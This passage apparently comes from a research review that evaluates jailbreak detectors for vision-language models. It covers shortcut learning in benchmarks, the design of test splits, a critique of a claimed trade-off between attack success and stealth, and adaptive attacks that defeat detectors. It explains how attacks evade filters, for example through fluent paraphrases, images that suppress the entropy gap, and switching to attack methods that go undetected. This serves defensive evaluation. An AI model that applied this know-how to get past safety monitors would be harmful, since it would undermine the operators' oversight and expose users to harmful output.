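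Reversing the score would raise CIDER's AUROC on MML to 0.759 but lower its AUROC on JOOD from 0.740 to 0.260. Reversing GradSafe's score would give an AUROC of 0.944 on UMK and zero on MML. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the right direction. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would avoid the choice, but false positives from both ends would count toward the tolerable FPR, so each threshold would have to be stricter and would catch fewer attacks.

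### The same attacks with different benign inputs

AUROC measures how well a detector separates attacks from benign inputs, so changing the benign inputs can change the score even if the attacks stay the same. When Liang and colleagues replaced SEED-Bench with MM-Vet2, a more varied set of visual tasks, JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA fell from 0.729 to 0.481, and LoD's fell from above 0.999 to 0.980. Most averages dropped, but HiddenDetect's rose from 0.676 to 0.816 on Qwen2.5-VL.

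LoD's score is an error that should be small for safe inputs. These scores on LLaVA show why LoD's results on SEED-Bench were nearly perfect.

| Inputs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench (benign) | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| MM-Vet2 (benign) | 0.000 | 0.107 | 0.747 |
| MML attacks | 0.443 | 0.480 | 0.536 |
| UMK attacks | 0.205 | 0.519 | 0.827 |
| HADES attacks | 0.245 | 0.897 | 0.967 |

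Every MML attack scored higher than every SEED-Bench input, so any threshold between 0.238 and 0.443 separates them completely. With SEED-Bench as the benign set, LoD caught all the MML attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The revised paper used MM-Vet2, and some of its inputs scored higher than every MML attack. At the same false positive rate, LoD caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three VLMs, although its AUROC for MML on LLaVA was still 0.965. With 400 benign inputs, about five that score above the attacks are enough to produce this result.

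The average error was also 11 times higher for MM-Vet2 than for SEED-Bench, although both are harmless. LoD learned what normal inputs look like from GQA, another set of questions about pictures, so SEED-Bench probably resembled its training data. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), who introduced RCS in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, report that detectors trained on a single class tend to confuse unfamiliar benign inputs with malicious ones.

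Two checks in the revised LoD paper count in its favour. On exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics, the average error on LLaVA was between 0.029 and 0.113, far below the attack averages of 0.48 to 0.90. An unfamiliar subject therefore doesn't by itself make an input look like an attack. However, averages don't show how the few highest-scoring inputs would affect a strict threshold. Liang and colleagues also replaced the source of the harmful training prompts, and the average AUROC stayed the same or rose slightly on all three VLMs.

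SelfGuard was less sensitive to the choice of benign test set. After training on MM-Vet, its AUROC against JailBreakV-28K attacks was 0.977 with MM-Vet as the benign test set and 0.972 with SEED-Bench. Training on SEED-Bench instead gave lower scores on both test sets, so MM-Vet may be better training data.

The table also shows that a large number of attacks can provide very little evidence. LoD gives the MML attacks such similar scores that a given threshold will tend to catch either all of them or none, so 400 such attacks are closer to one test case than to 400 separate ones.

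Attacks with the same name can also use quite different inputs. When Liang and colleagues enlarged their attack sets, LoD's averages barely changed, but GradSafe's AUROC for the flowchart attack on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.959 to 0.604. That drop is far larger than chance would explain, so the larger set must have had a different mix of inputs.

### How a text-spotter can get a perfect score

Suppose every attack in a test set contains rendered text and every benign image is a photograph without text. A program that only checks whether an image contains text would have an AUROC of 1, a TPR of 100 percent and an FPR of zero on this set. On other images, it would flag harmless ones that contain text, such as a bus timetable, and miss every attack that uses a photograph without text.

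If 30 percent of the benign images were documents or screenshots, each attack would tie with those images and outrank the other 70 percent. Ties count as half, so the same program's AUROC would fall to 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 0.85. If all the benign images contained text, it would be 0.5.

A shortcut is a feature that separates the two classes in the test data but has no necessary connection with what the detector should find. Shortcuts are a particular risk when the attacks come from one dataset and the benign inputs from another, because any difference between the datasets also separates the classes. Image size, file compression, question length and the question writers' habits can all become shortcuts. A near-perfect result on such a test shows that the detector can tell the two datasets apart, but not which differences it relies on.

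Matching the benign images to the attacks can remove an apparent signal. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that neither entropy nor file size reliably distinguished the images of four published attack families from benign images of matching size. Kao and colleagues' entropy-gap detector uses a different statistic, but its test used ImageNet photographs that were not matched to the attack images in size.

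### SelfGuard's rendered-text control

Jing and colleagues tested for the text-spotter problem directly. They varied the fonts, sizes and colours in FigStep's typographic attacks and covered parts of some images. They also rendered benign prompts from XSTest in FigStep's style, with the same kinds of variation. The table shows each detector's AUROC when the benign class is ordinary MM-Vet inputs and when it is the rendered XSTest prompts.

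| Detector | Benign inputs from MM-Vet | Benign prompts as rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect, 13 billion parameters | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| HiddenDetect, 7 billion parameters | 0.810 | 0.170 |

SelfGuard's score barely changed, so it can't be relying on the presence of rendered text here. The other detectors' scores fell by 0.28 to 0.64.

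These losses don't prove that the other detectors relied only on the presence of rendered text. A detector that did would fall to 0.5, but the smaller HiddenDetect fell to 0.170, so it rated the benign prompts as more suspicious than the attacks in 83 percent of pairs. XSTest's benign prompts resemble harmful ones, so the control changed the wording as well as the format. HiddenDetect's list of alarming words is a likely cause of its low score. Rendering ordinary questions in the same style would show how much of each loss came from the format alone.

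SelfGuard may also have relied on a shortcut. Each rendered benign prompt came with the typed instruction to answer the question in the image, but Jing and colleagues don't say whether the attacks did too. If the attacks lacked that instruction, SelfGuard could have separated the classes from the typed text without using the image. An evaluator can check this by replacing every image with the same blank one. If AUROC stays high, the typed text is enough to separate the classes.

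Another result suggests that style affects these scores. Changing the fonts and covering parts of the text should make attacks harder to recognise, but SelfGuard's AUROC against MM-Vet was higher on the altered attacks (0.999) than on the original FigStep set (0.982). Both versions of HiddenDetect also improved, while JailDAM got worse. The benign MM-Vet images were not altered in this way, so the alterations may have made the attacks stand out.

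### Evidence of shortcuts in text detectors

The most detailed studies of shortcuts used text alone. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes trained on a model's hidden states. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but often failed completely on other datasets. One probe on Gemma 3 was 99.4 percent accurate on familiar data but caught none of the harmful prompts from HarmBench.

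A catch rate of zero suggests that the probe learned the wrong distinction. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its benign ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions. The probe may therefore have learned to tell questions from instructions, which would lead it to classify harmful instructions as benign. LoD's classifiers also trained on questions and instructions, so they face a similar risk.

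Three further experiments by Wang and colleagues support the idea that such probes rely on surface patterns:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was between 84 and 100 percent accurate on the same familiar data, usually above 95 percent. A detector doesn't need hidden states to score well on such a test.
- The researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless prompts.
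- When the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts, the share that the probes classified correctly rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The meaning was the same, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on a larger scale, again with text alone, using 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. These covered jailbreaks, prompt injections, openly harmful requests and benign text. With the usual random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

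An official test split doesn't avoid the problem if the training data come from the same dataset. On one collection of attacks, the probe was 99.5 percent accurate on the official test split after training on the rest of the collection, but only 79.4 percent accurate when Fomin left the collection out of training.

A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from, with 89 percent accuracy from the hidden states and 96.6 percent from a set of features derived from them. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising one of them is enough to label its prompts correctly.

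Still, shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Fomin identified 14 influential features that were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data, but removing them changed AUROC by only 0.001. Other features may have replaced them, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Leaving out a dataset also removes its kind of attack from training, so some of the drop may come from real differences between attacks. Seven standard techniques for handling differences between datasets changed results by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

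Asking the model to classify the user's message helps somewhat. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to do this after the message and took the hidden states from the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised average AUROC by nearly 0.04 on Llama 3.1, about 0.03 on Gemma 4 and less than 0.01 on Qwen 3.5. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". This study also used only text.

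The direct evidence that VLMs learn shortcuts is about the models' own refusals. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that training VLMs to refuse harmful requests can teach them to react to particular words in the question, so that changing one word gets past the refusal. A detector trained on the same kind of data could learn the same cues, but the paper did not test detectors.

### Designing the test split

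A sound test separates the effects of attack type, input format and data source. The table sketches one way to do this with five attack families, labelled A to E.

| Part | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Families A and B, with requests from source 1 | Source 1, some of them in the formats of A and B |
| Validation | Family C, with requests from source 2 | Source 2, some of them in the format of C |
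| Test | Families D and E, with requests from source 3 | Source 3, some of them in the formats of D and E |

A detector trained only on benign or openly harmful inputs needs no attacks in its training data, but the rest of the table still applies.

Evaluators should group attacks by method and hold out whole families, because datasets with different names often use the same method. For example, JailBreakV-28K's image attacks use the same methods as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, so they aren't unfamiliar to a detector trained on those two datasets. Fomin similarly merged two datasets because both used the same system prompts. If there are only a few families, evaluators can leave out each in turn. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), another text-only study, does this for types of jailbreak prompt.

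The training and test sets also need different underlying requests. If a request appears in both under different disguises, the detector may recognise its topic. Within the test set, it helps to use the same requests for every attack family, so that differences between families come from the disguise. Liang and colleagues did this for four of their five attacks.

For each attack family, the test should include harmless requests with the same layout, typed instruction, image size and file type as the attacks. Wang and colleagues varied one factor at a time when testing models in MMJailBench. A test of detectors could do the same and add harmless requests to every combination. If the detector's target is manipulative form, however, the benign class should contain ordinary documents instead of harmless requests in an attack's format.

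Benign test inputs should come from a dataset that wasn't used to train the detector or set its threshold. Ideally, the harmful and benign inputs should come from the same source, such as one group of writers following the same instructions. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should repeat the test with at least two benign sets, as Liang and colleagues did. To compare families fairly, the evaluator should rank them all against the same benign inputs, as David and Fomin do, and report results on the matched benign inputs separately.

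A few quick checks can expose a weak test before anyone relies on it. If a program that only detects text, counts words or measures image size does nearly as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector does anything more sophisticated. If the detector scores one benign dataset well above another, it is responding to differences unrelated to attacks.

The number of attack families limits what even a well-designed test can show. If a detector handles all five families when each is left out in turn, it could still fail on up to 45 percent of families at 95 percent confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. This bound also assumes that future attacks resemble a random draw from the same pool, which is unlikely once attackers design around the detector.

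## Whether attackers must give up success to gain stealth

An attacker who knows about a detector may be able to change an attack to evade it. If the change makes the attack less likely to work, even a simple detector is worth running, because it pushes attackers towards weaker attacks. Otherwise, the detector stops only attackers who don't know about it.

Kao and colleagues claim a "fundamental trade-off" between how well an attack works and how stealthy it is, so that stronger attacks are easier to detect. They support this with a theorem, a corollary that connects the theorem to their entropy-gap detector, and success rates on five VLMs. The theorem holds, but the corollary doesn't follow from it, and some of the success rates support the trade-off while others count against it.

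### Fano's inequality and the chance of failure

The derivation appears in a preprint of the same study, *Information-Theoretical Principled Tradeoff between Jailbreakability and Stealthiness on Vision Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024). In its set-up, an attacker picks one response $X$ from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$ of harmful responses and conveys it through a text $Y_1$ and an image $Y_2$. The VLM then produces a response $\hat X$ based on the text and image. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often the two responses can match:

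$$P_e = \Pr(\hat X \neq X) \ge \frac{H(X) - I(X; Y_1, Y_2) - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{X}|}.$$

- $P_e$ is the probability of failure, meaning that the model's response differs from the one the attacker picked.
- $H(X)$ is the entropy of the choice, or how uncertain it is, in bits, before anyone sees the input.
- $I(X; Y_1, Y_2)$ is the mutual information, or how many bits of that uncertainty the text and image remove.
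- $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible responses.

For example, Kao and colleagues take 1,730 words and phrases from a list that websites use to filter profanity. The base-2 logarithm of 1,730 is 10.76, so if the choice has 10 bits of entropy and the input shares 2 bits with it, the failure rate is at least (10 − 2 − 1) / 10.76, or 65 percent. With 8 shared bits, it is at least 9 percent. These figures come from the formula alone, not from tests on a VLM.

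The inequality makes intuitive sense, because a model can't reliably give the response the attacker has in mind if the input reveals little about it. But it sets only a minimum failure rate. If that minimum is 9 percent, the attack could succeed 91 percent of the time, or it could never succeed because the model understands the request and refuses. The set-up doesn't account for refusals, since it requires the model's output to be one of the harmful responses.

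Failure here is also different from a failed jailbreak. A model that always gave a harmful response, but never the one the attacker picked, would have a $P_e$ of 100 percent and an ASR of 100 percent. If we instead treat the outcome as either harmful or harmless, $\mathcal{X}$ has two members and $H(X)$ is at most 1 bit. The numerator is never positive in that case, so the bound places no limit on success.

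Kao and colleagues also conclude that a longer blacklist lowers the jailbreak success rate, but their formula gives the opposite result when the entropy is held fixed. At 10 bits of entropy and 2 shared bits, lengthening the list to about a million words would lower the minimum failure rate from 65 to 35 percent. The minimum rises only if the entropy also grows, for instance to 85 percent if all million words were equally likely. Moreover, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of responses an attacker might want, which needn't match the list of words a filter blocks.

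### The missing step to the entropy gap

The theorem includes neither a detector nor a measure of stealth, so the trade-off depends on the corollary. The corollary divides the image into two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the text into a prefix and a suffix. According to the corollary, minimising the squared difference in entropy between the two parts of each also minimises the mutual information. An attacker who evened out an image's entropy to escape the entropy-gap detector would then convey less about the desired response and fail more often.

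The proof never establishes this. It starts from the fact that the mutual information can't exceed a sum of entropies, which includes the entropy of the image. For the image, it then argues that

$$H(Y_2) \le H(R_1) + H(R_2) \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\big(H(R_1) - H(R_2)\big)^2 + 2H(R_1)H(R_2)}.$$

The gap between the two entropies appears only in the last expression, which is a looser limit than the plain sum before it. If $S$ is the sum and $d$ is the gap, the last expression equals $\sqrt{S^2 + d^2}$. With entropies of 2 and 6 bits, the sum is 8 and the looser limit is about 8.9. With 4 and 4 bits, both are 8. Closing the gap therefore removes only the slack added in the proof, and the tighter limit stays at 8 bits.

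A gap of zero is also compatible with any sum, since both regions could have 1 bit or both could have 7. Even if the tighter limit did fall, the mutual information could stay the same, because it may already have been well below that limit.

The corollary and the detector also use different kinds of entropy. In the corollary, $H(R_1)$ measures uncertainty about the region's content across all the images the attacker might send. The detector measures how varied the pixel intensities are within one image. If an attacker chooses among 1,024 equally likely pages of pure black text on white, $H(R_1)$ is 10 bits, but the pixel intensities within each page have at most 1 bit of entropy. Such a page can therefore convey the whole request with almost no gap.

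Elsewhere in the preprint, Kao and colleagues replace the mutual information with a baseline plus a multiple of the gap. The trade-off follows directly, but only because they assume that information rises with the gap. They neither derive this relationship nor estimate the multiplier.

The same passage counts the information in the text or in the image, whichever is smaller, instead of what the two convey together. Suppose the response takes 10 bits to specify, and the text supplies 5 of them and the image the other 5. This method gives a minimum failure rate of 37 percent, although the two inputs together identify the response completely. The method would be valid if the model's answer depended on the response only through the text and also only through the image, as the set-up assumes. But a VLM combines the two inputs, and some attacks exploit this by pairing a text and an image that are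 each harmless alone.

Kao and colleagues still claim the trade-off in the abstract of the version they published in December 2025, and they still base it on Fano's inequality. That inequality can't establish the trade-off without a separate argument that a smaller gap forces an attacker to convey less.

### A limit that applies to every detector

Hypothesis testing provides a firmer limit on detection. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's flags pick out one set of inputs. Attacks fall in that set at a rate equal to the TPR, and benign inputs at a rate equal to the FPR. Therefore

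$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \text{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between attacks and benign inputs. At a distance of 0.3 and an FPR of 1 percent, no detector can have a TPR above 31 percent, whatever it measures.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this inequality to limit AUROC as well. The paper is about telling machine-written text from human writing, but the proof works for any two distributions. Since the TPR is at most FPR + TV, and never more than 1, averaging it over all false positive rates gives

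$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

| Total variation distance | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 0.980 |

Even the best detector's TPR can be far below the value in the middle column. Suppose 50 percent of attacks and 20 percent of benign inputs have some feature, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The distance is 0.3, but a detector with an FPR of 1 percent can flag only one in 20 of the inputs with the feature, so its TPR is 2.5 percent.

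Nobody can compute the distance for real traffic, because that would require the probability of every possible image and question under both distributions. The limit is still useful for reasoning about stealth because it applies to every possible detector, not just those that use one particular statistic.

### The trade-off that does hold

The same inequality leads to a valid trade-off between success and stealth. Imagine a detector that flags an input whenever the VLM gives a harmful answer to it. Its TPR is the attack's ASR, and its FPR is the share $b$ of benign inputs that draw a harmful answer, so

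$$\text{ASR} - b \le \text{TV}.$$

An attack that perfectly imitated benign traffic would draw harmful answers no more often than benign inputs do. If benign inputs almost never draw harmful answers, an attack that works 60 percent of the time must be at a distance of at least about 0.6 from benign traffic.

However, this detector has to run the model and judge every answer correctly. The inequality doesn't imply that the entropy gap, or any other statistic that takes little compute, must grow as an attack gets stronger. It also doesn't imply that weak attacks are stealthy. A typed harmful request that the model always refuses has an ASR of zero, but a guard model could still flag it easily.

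Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models have harmful prompts that no fast filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. The model can do that computation, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't. Because the harmful prompts succeed, their distribution must be far from that of innocent prompts in total variation, so a detector with unlimited computation could tell them apart even though every fast filter does little better than guess.

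This shows that an effective attack need not be conspicuous to any input filter that is practical to run. It is weak evidence about today's VLMs, because Ball and colleagues designed the models specifically for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behaviour may be contrived. The result also covers only filters outside the model, not detectors that read its hidden states.

Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on checking answers. For some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This limit matters most for answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

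### Why losing one trace may leave others

A detector that uses a single statistic ignores everything else about the input, so an attack can match a benign input on that statistic and still differ greatly from it overall. For example, two pages with the same layout can have nearly the same entropy gap even if one contains a harmful request and the other a recipe.

Applied in reverse, the AUROC limit gives a minimum total variation distance between the attack images and the photographs in the test, but this minimum is of little use when the detector fails. The entropy gap's mean AUROC of 0.98 on HADES implies a distance of at least 0.8. Its mean of 0.52 on the stealthiness-aware images implies a distance of at least 0.02, so the true distance could be anything from 0.02 to 1.

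A jailbreak can change the pixels more freely than it can discard the request's meaning, because the VLM can't answer the request unless the text and image together convey what the attacker wants. A guard model could therefore still find the request if it combines text and image as well as the VLM does.

Studies of models' internal activity give some support to the idea that other traces remain. *What Intermediate Layers Know* examines text jailbreaks using predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Jailbreaks leave little trace in summary figures such as the mean and variance of entropy, but the way entropy changes from one token to the next helps identify them.

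For VLMs, *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* describes a detector based on "JailNeurons", individual units at each layer related to jailbreaking. These differ from the units that explain why a model refuses an ordinary harmful question. This fits the idea that getting around a refusal leaves its own signs inside the model, but it doesn't show that the signs survive when an attacker tries to remove them.

Not all the evidence on internal signals favours defenders, though. *Risk Awareness Injection* measured the distance between visual tokens and unsafe words and found that, by this measure, successful attacks were less conspicuous than failed ones, the reverse of the claimed trade-off.

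### Success rates on five VLMs

The stealthiness-aware method generates natural-looking images and rejects any with a large entropy gap. Kao and colleagues compared it with other attacks on three open and two commercial models. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), with a dash where they report no result.

| Model | No attack | Optimised noise | FigStep | HADES | Stealthiness-aware |
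|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 | – | 0.39 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | – | 0.10 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.34 | – | 0.49 |
| Gemini | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Testing the claim requires a success rate and a detection score for each attack on the same requests. Only HADES and the stealthiness-aware images have both. The optimised noise and FigStep have no entropy-gap scores, and MM-SafetyBench has entropy-gap scores but no success rates.

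The Gemini result is therefore the best evidence for a trade-off. HADES was far easier to detect than the stealthiness-aware images, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 8 percentage points higher. If each rate covers all 750 HADES instructions, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But more than half of the difference comes from the violence scenario, where ASR was 0.31 for HADES and 0.09 for the stealthiness-aware images. In the self-harm scenario, the stealthiness-aware images did slightly better, with an ASR of 0.27 against 0.25 for HADES.

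Comparing two attacks also can't show that stealth caused the lower success rate, because HADES differs from the stealthiness-aware method in much more than its entropy gap. The most direct test would be to run the stealthiness-aware method with and without its entropy check and compare the success rates, but the preprint's ablations cover other parts of the method.

GPT-4o resisted almost every attack, and its ASR of 0.01 is too low to show a difference between them, so its result is uninformative. A model that complied with nearly everything would also be uninformative, because an attacker could gain stealth while losing little success.

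On the open models, the stealthiness-aware images succeeded at least as often as the other attacks. This is evidence against a trade-off between success and stealth if optimised noise and FigStep are more conspicuous than those images. That assumption is doubtful if conspicuousness is measured by the entropy gap, because FigStep's plain pages of text probably have small gaps.

The differences between attacks on LLaVA are also small. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 27 more of the 500 questions with the stealthiness-aware images than with no attack. Chance could produce a difference of about 30 between two independent samples of 500. A paired comparison might be more precise, since both conditions used the same questions, but it would require each question's result.

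LLaVA's ASR was 0.34 without any attack, so most of its harmful answers didn't depend on one. On InstructBLIP, FigStep lowered the ASR from 0.44 to 0.34. An attack's own contribution is its ASR minus the ASR without an attack, which the preprint doesn't report for Gemini or GPT-4o.

### The choice of judge can reverse the result

Kao and colleagues had a language model rate each answer for harmful or toxic content. They didn't tell it to check whether the answer fulfils the request, so it could count a rude but useless reply as a success and a calm reply with usable instructions as a failure. They also compared the answers using three measures of word overlap and similarity, but the scores were almost the same with every attack and with no attack. They concluded that these measures don't capture whether a response is effective.

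An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open text-only models with 50 harmful requests and judged the answers in three ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less widely used language had an average ASR of 96.0 percent when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent when a language model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English.

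The same data allow a rough test of the trade-off for text. Gibberish suffixes are easy to detect with a perplexity filter, while persuasive paraphrases written by a language model should read like ordinary English. The table gives each attack's ASR across the three models.

| Judge | Gibberish suffix | Persuasive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 21.3% | 6.7% |
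| Language model scoring the content | 26.7% | 52.7% |

The conspicuous attack scores higher under the first two judges, and the fluent one scores much higher under the third. The third is probably closest to what an operator cares about, because its score depends on the content of the answer. But the comparison is uneven, because the paraphrases had five attempts per request and the suffix attack had one. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't measure perplexity, so the difference in stealth is an inference from other studies.

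Pratap and colleagues got fluent jailbreaks past a perplexity filter, so a jailbreak can succeed without high perplexity. Their results don't establish whether a more conspicuous attack would have been more successful.

Researchers have measured more directly how much quality machine-written text loses when it is changed to evade detection. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, the loss was small. The researchers paraphrased text containing a watermark, a statistical pattern that a text generator adds so that others can identify its output. After five rounds, the detector's TPR at a 1 percent FPR had fallen from 99.8 percent to below 20 percent. Perplexity, used here as a measure of text quality, rose from 5.5 to 8.7 with one paraphrasing model and 10.5 with another. Human raters judged that 70 percent of the first model's paraphrases preserved the content well.

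A similar test for jailbreaks would use one attack method and record each input's detector score and whether the model gave a harmful answer. If successful inputs scored higher than failed ones for the same requests, that would be evidence for the trade-off. Evaluators could run this test on existing attack sets.

### Repeated attempts

An attack's success rate can also rise without any change to the input. When Nguyen and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, the language-model judge counted a success for none of them. When they sent each request 100 times and selected one answer for judging, it counted a success for half of them. The copies of each request were identical, so a detector that scores inputs one at a time would have scored them all the same.

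Attacks can be compared only if each gets the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. In one of their experiments, changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned one attack's lead of 32 percentage points over another into a deficit of 50.

Repetition makes an attacker easier to detect if the operator considers all of an account's inputs together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that as the number of samples from one source grows, the total variation distance between two kinds of source approaches 1 exponentially fast. By the same reasoning, attack inputs that are hard to classify individually can become easy to classify together.

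Suppose a detector flags only 10 percent of attacks and 1 percent of benign inputs, and an operator reviews any account with at least five flags in 90 inputs. If flags occur independently, this rule catches about 95 percent of accounts that send 90 attacks and about 0.2 percent of accounts that send 90 benign inputs. Real flags aren't fully independent, because some people regularly send unusual but benign inputs. The detector would also flag either all exact repeats of an input or none of them, so the operator should count repeated requests too, whatever their scores.

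## Testing against attackers who adapt to the detector

Nearly every test described so far used attacks that existed before the detector did. The TPR from such a test is an average over the collected attacks, so it predicts future performance only while attackers keep using the same mix. If a detector catches 95 of 100 known attack methods, attackers who learn which five get through can all switch to those, and the TPR would fall from 95 percent to zero without any new attacks. Attackers who know how the detector works can also design new inputs that it will miss.

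*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper about defences for image classifiers, calls an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of that defence. The attacker is restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and do. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive test, because the old one was designed for the earlier version.

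### Ten detectors of altered images

Researchers first studied this problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person but make a classifier give the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of such images against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
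- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself, including its parameters.

A detector that fails against one of the three attackers will also fail against any stronger one. Most of the evidence on VLM detectors comes from tests on published attack sets, which cover only the first and weakest attacker.

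The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded all ten detectors. One detector had caught 98.5 percent of the zero-knowledge attacks on images of handwritten digits, but the perfect-knowledge attacker succeeded against it every time. Its only effect was to make the attacker change the images about 10 percent more on average. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

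These results apply only partly to jailbreaks. Making a VLM give a harmful answer is harder than making a classifier choose the wrong label. But Carlini and Wagner measured success by how little the attacker had to change the picture, and most jailbreaks don't need to keep the change small. A typographic attack, for example, doesn't need to resemble any particular harmless image.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

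Developers responded by running their own adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors, and circumvented every one, although almost all had passed their developers' adaptive tests. They sent their results to the developers, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

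A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, so researchers have to design a test for each defence. A paper's statement that it "includes adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless readers can judge how hard the attackers tried. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) think the difficulty of testing is a large part of why other researchers quickly refute most proposed defences.

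### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector is only slightly easier to build than a robust classifier, even though a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what the image shows.

Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts an unaltered image and labels it correctly. Suppose also that for every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. We can use it to build a second classifier that never rejects anything:

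1. Run the first classifier on the input, and if it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The second classifier labels every image correctly if the attacker has moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because the unaltered image lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and the first classifier accepts it. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the unaltered one, so its label must be correct.

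Tramèr's theorem shows that a detector that withstands alterations of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations half that size. The conversion requires a search that would take far too long to be practical. But the resulting classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a detector that handles 90 percent of images correctly at an alteration level of 8/255 of the pixel range implies a classifier that is 90 percent accurate at 4/255. The best known classifier reached about 79 percent at that level. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any known, and later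 tests broke many of them completely.

The theorem assumes that attacks are small changes to an input whose correct label stays the same. Among jailbreaks, faint optimised noise on an ordinary photograph comes closest to this. Typographic attacks and disguised wording aren't small changes to something harmless, so the theorem doesn't prove that detecting them is hard. It does give anyone whose detector seems to resist adaptive noise a reason to ask why the same technique hasn't made the VLM itself robust.

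### Four earlier detectors and MTK

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, report the most detailed results on adaptive attacks against detectors that read a model's internal activity. They tested MTK and four earlier detectors (HiddenDetect, GradSafe, HSF and SaP) on two text-only models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. SaP learns a region of the model's hidden states that it treats as safe and flags anything outside it.

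The attacker had full access to the model and the detector. The researchers set thresholds for a 5 percent false positive rate and tested on 500 benign prompts and 500 attacks. The measured false positive rate was between 3 and 9 percent. The ordinary attacks in the table are of the same basic kind as the adaptive ones but are not adapted to the detector.

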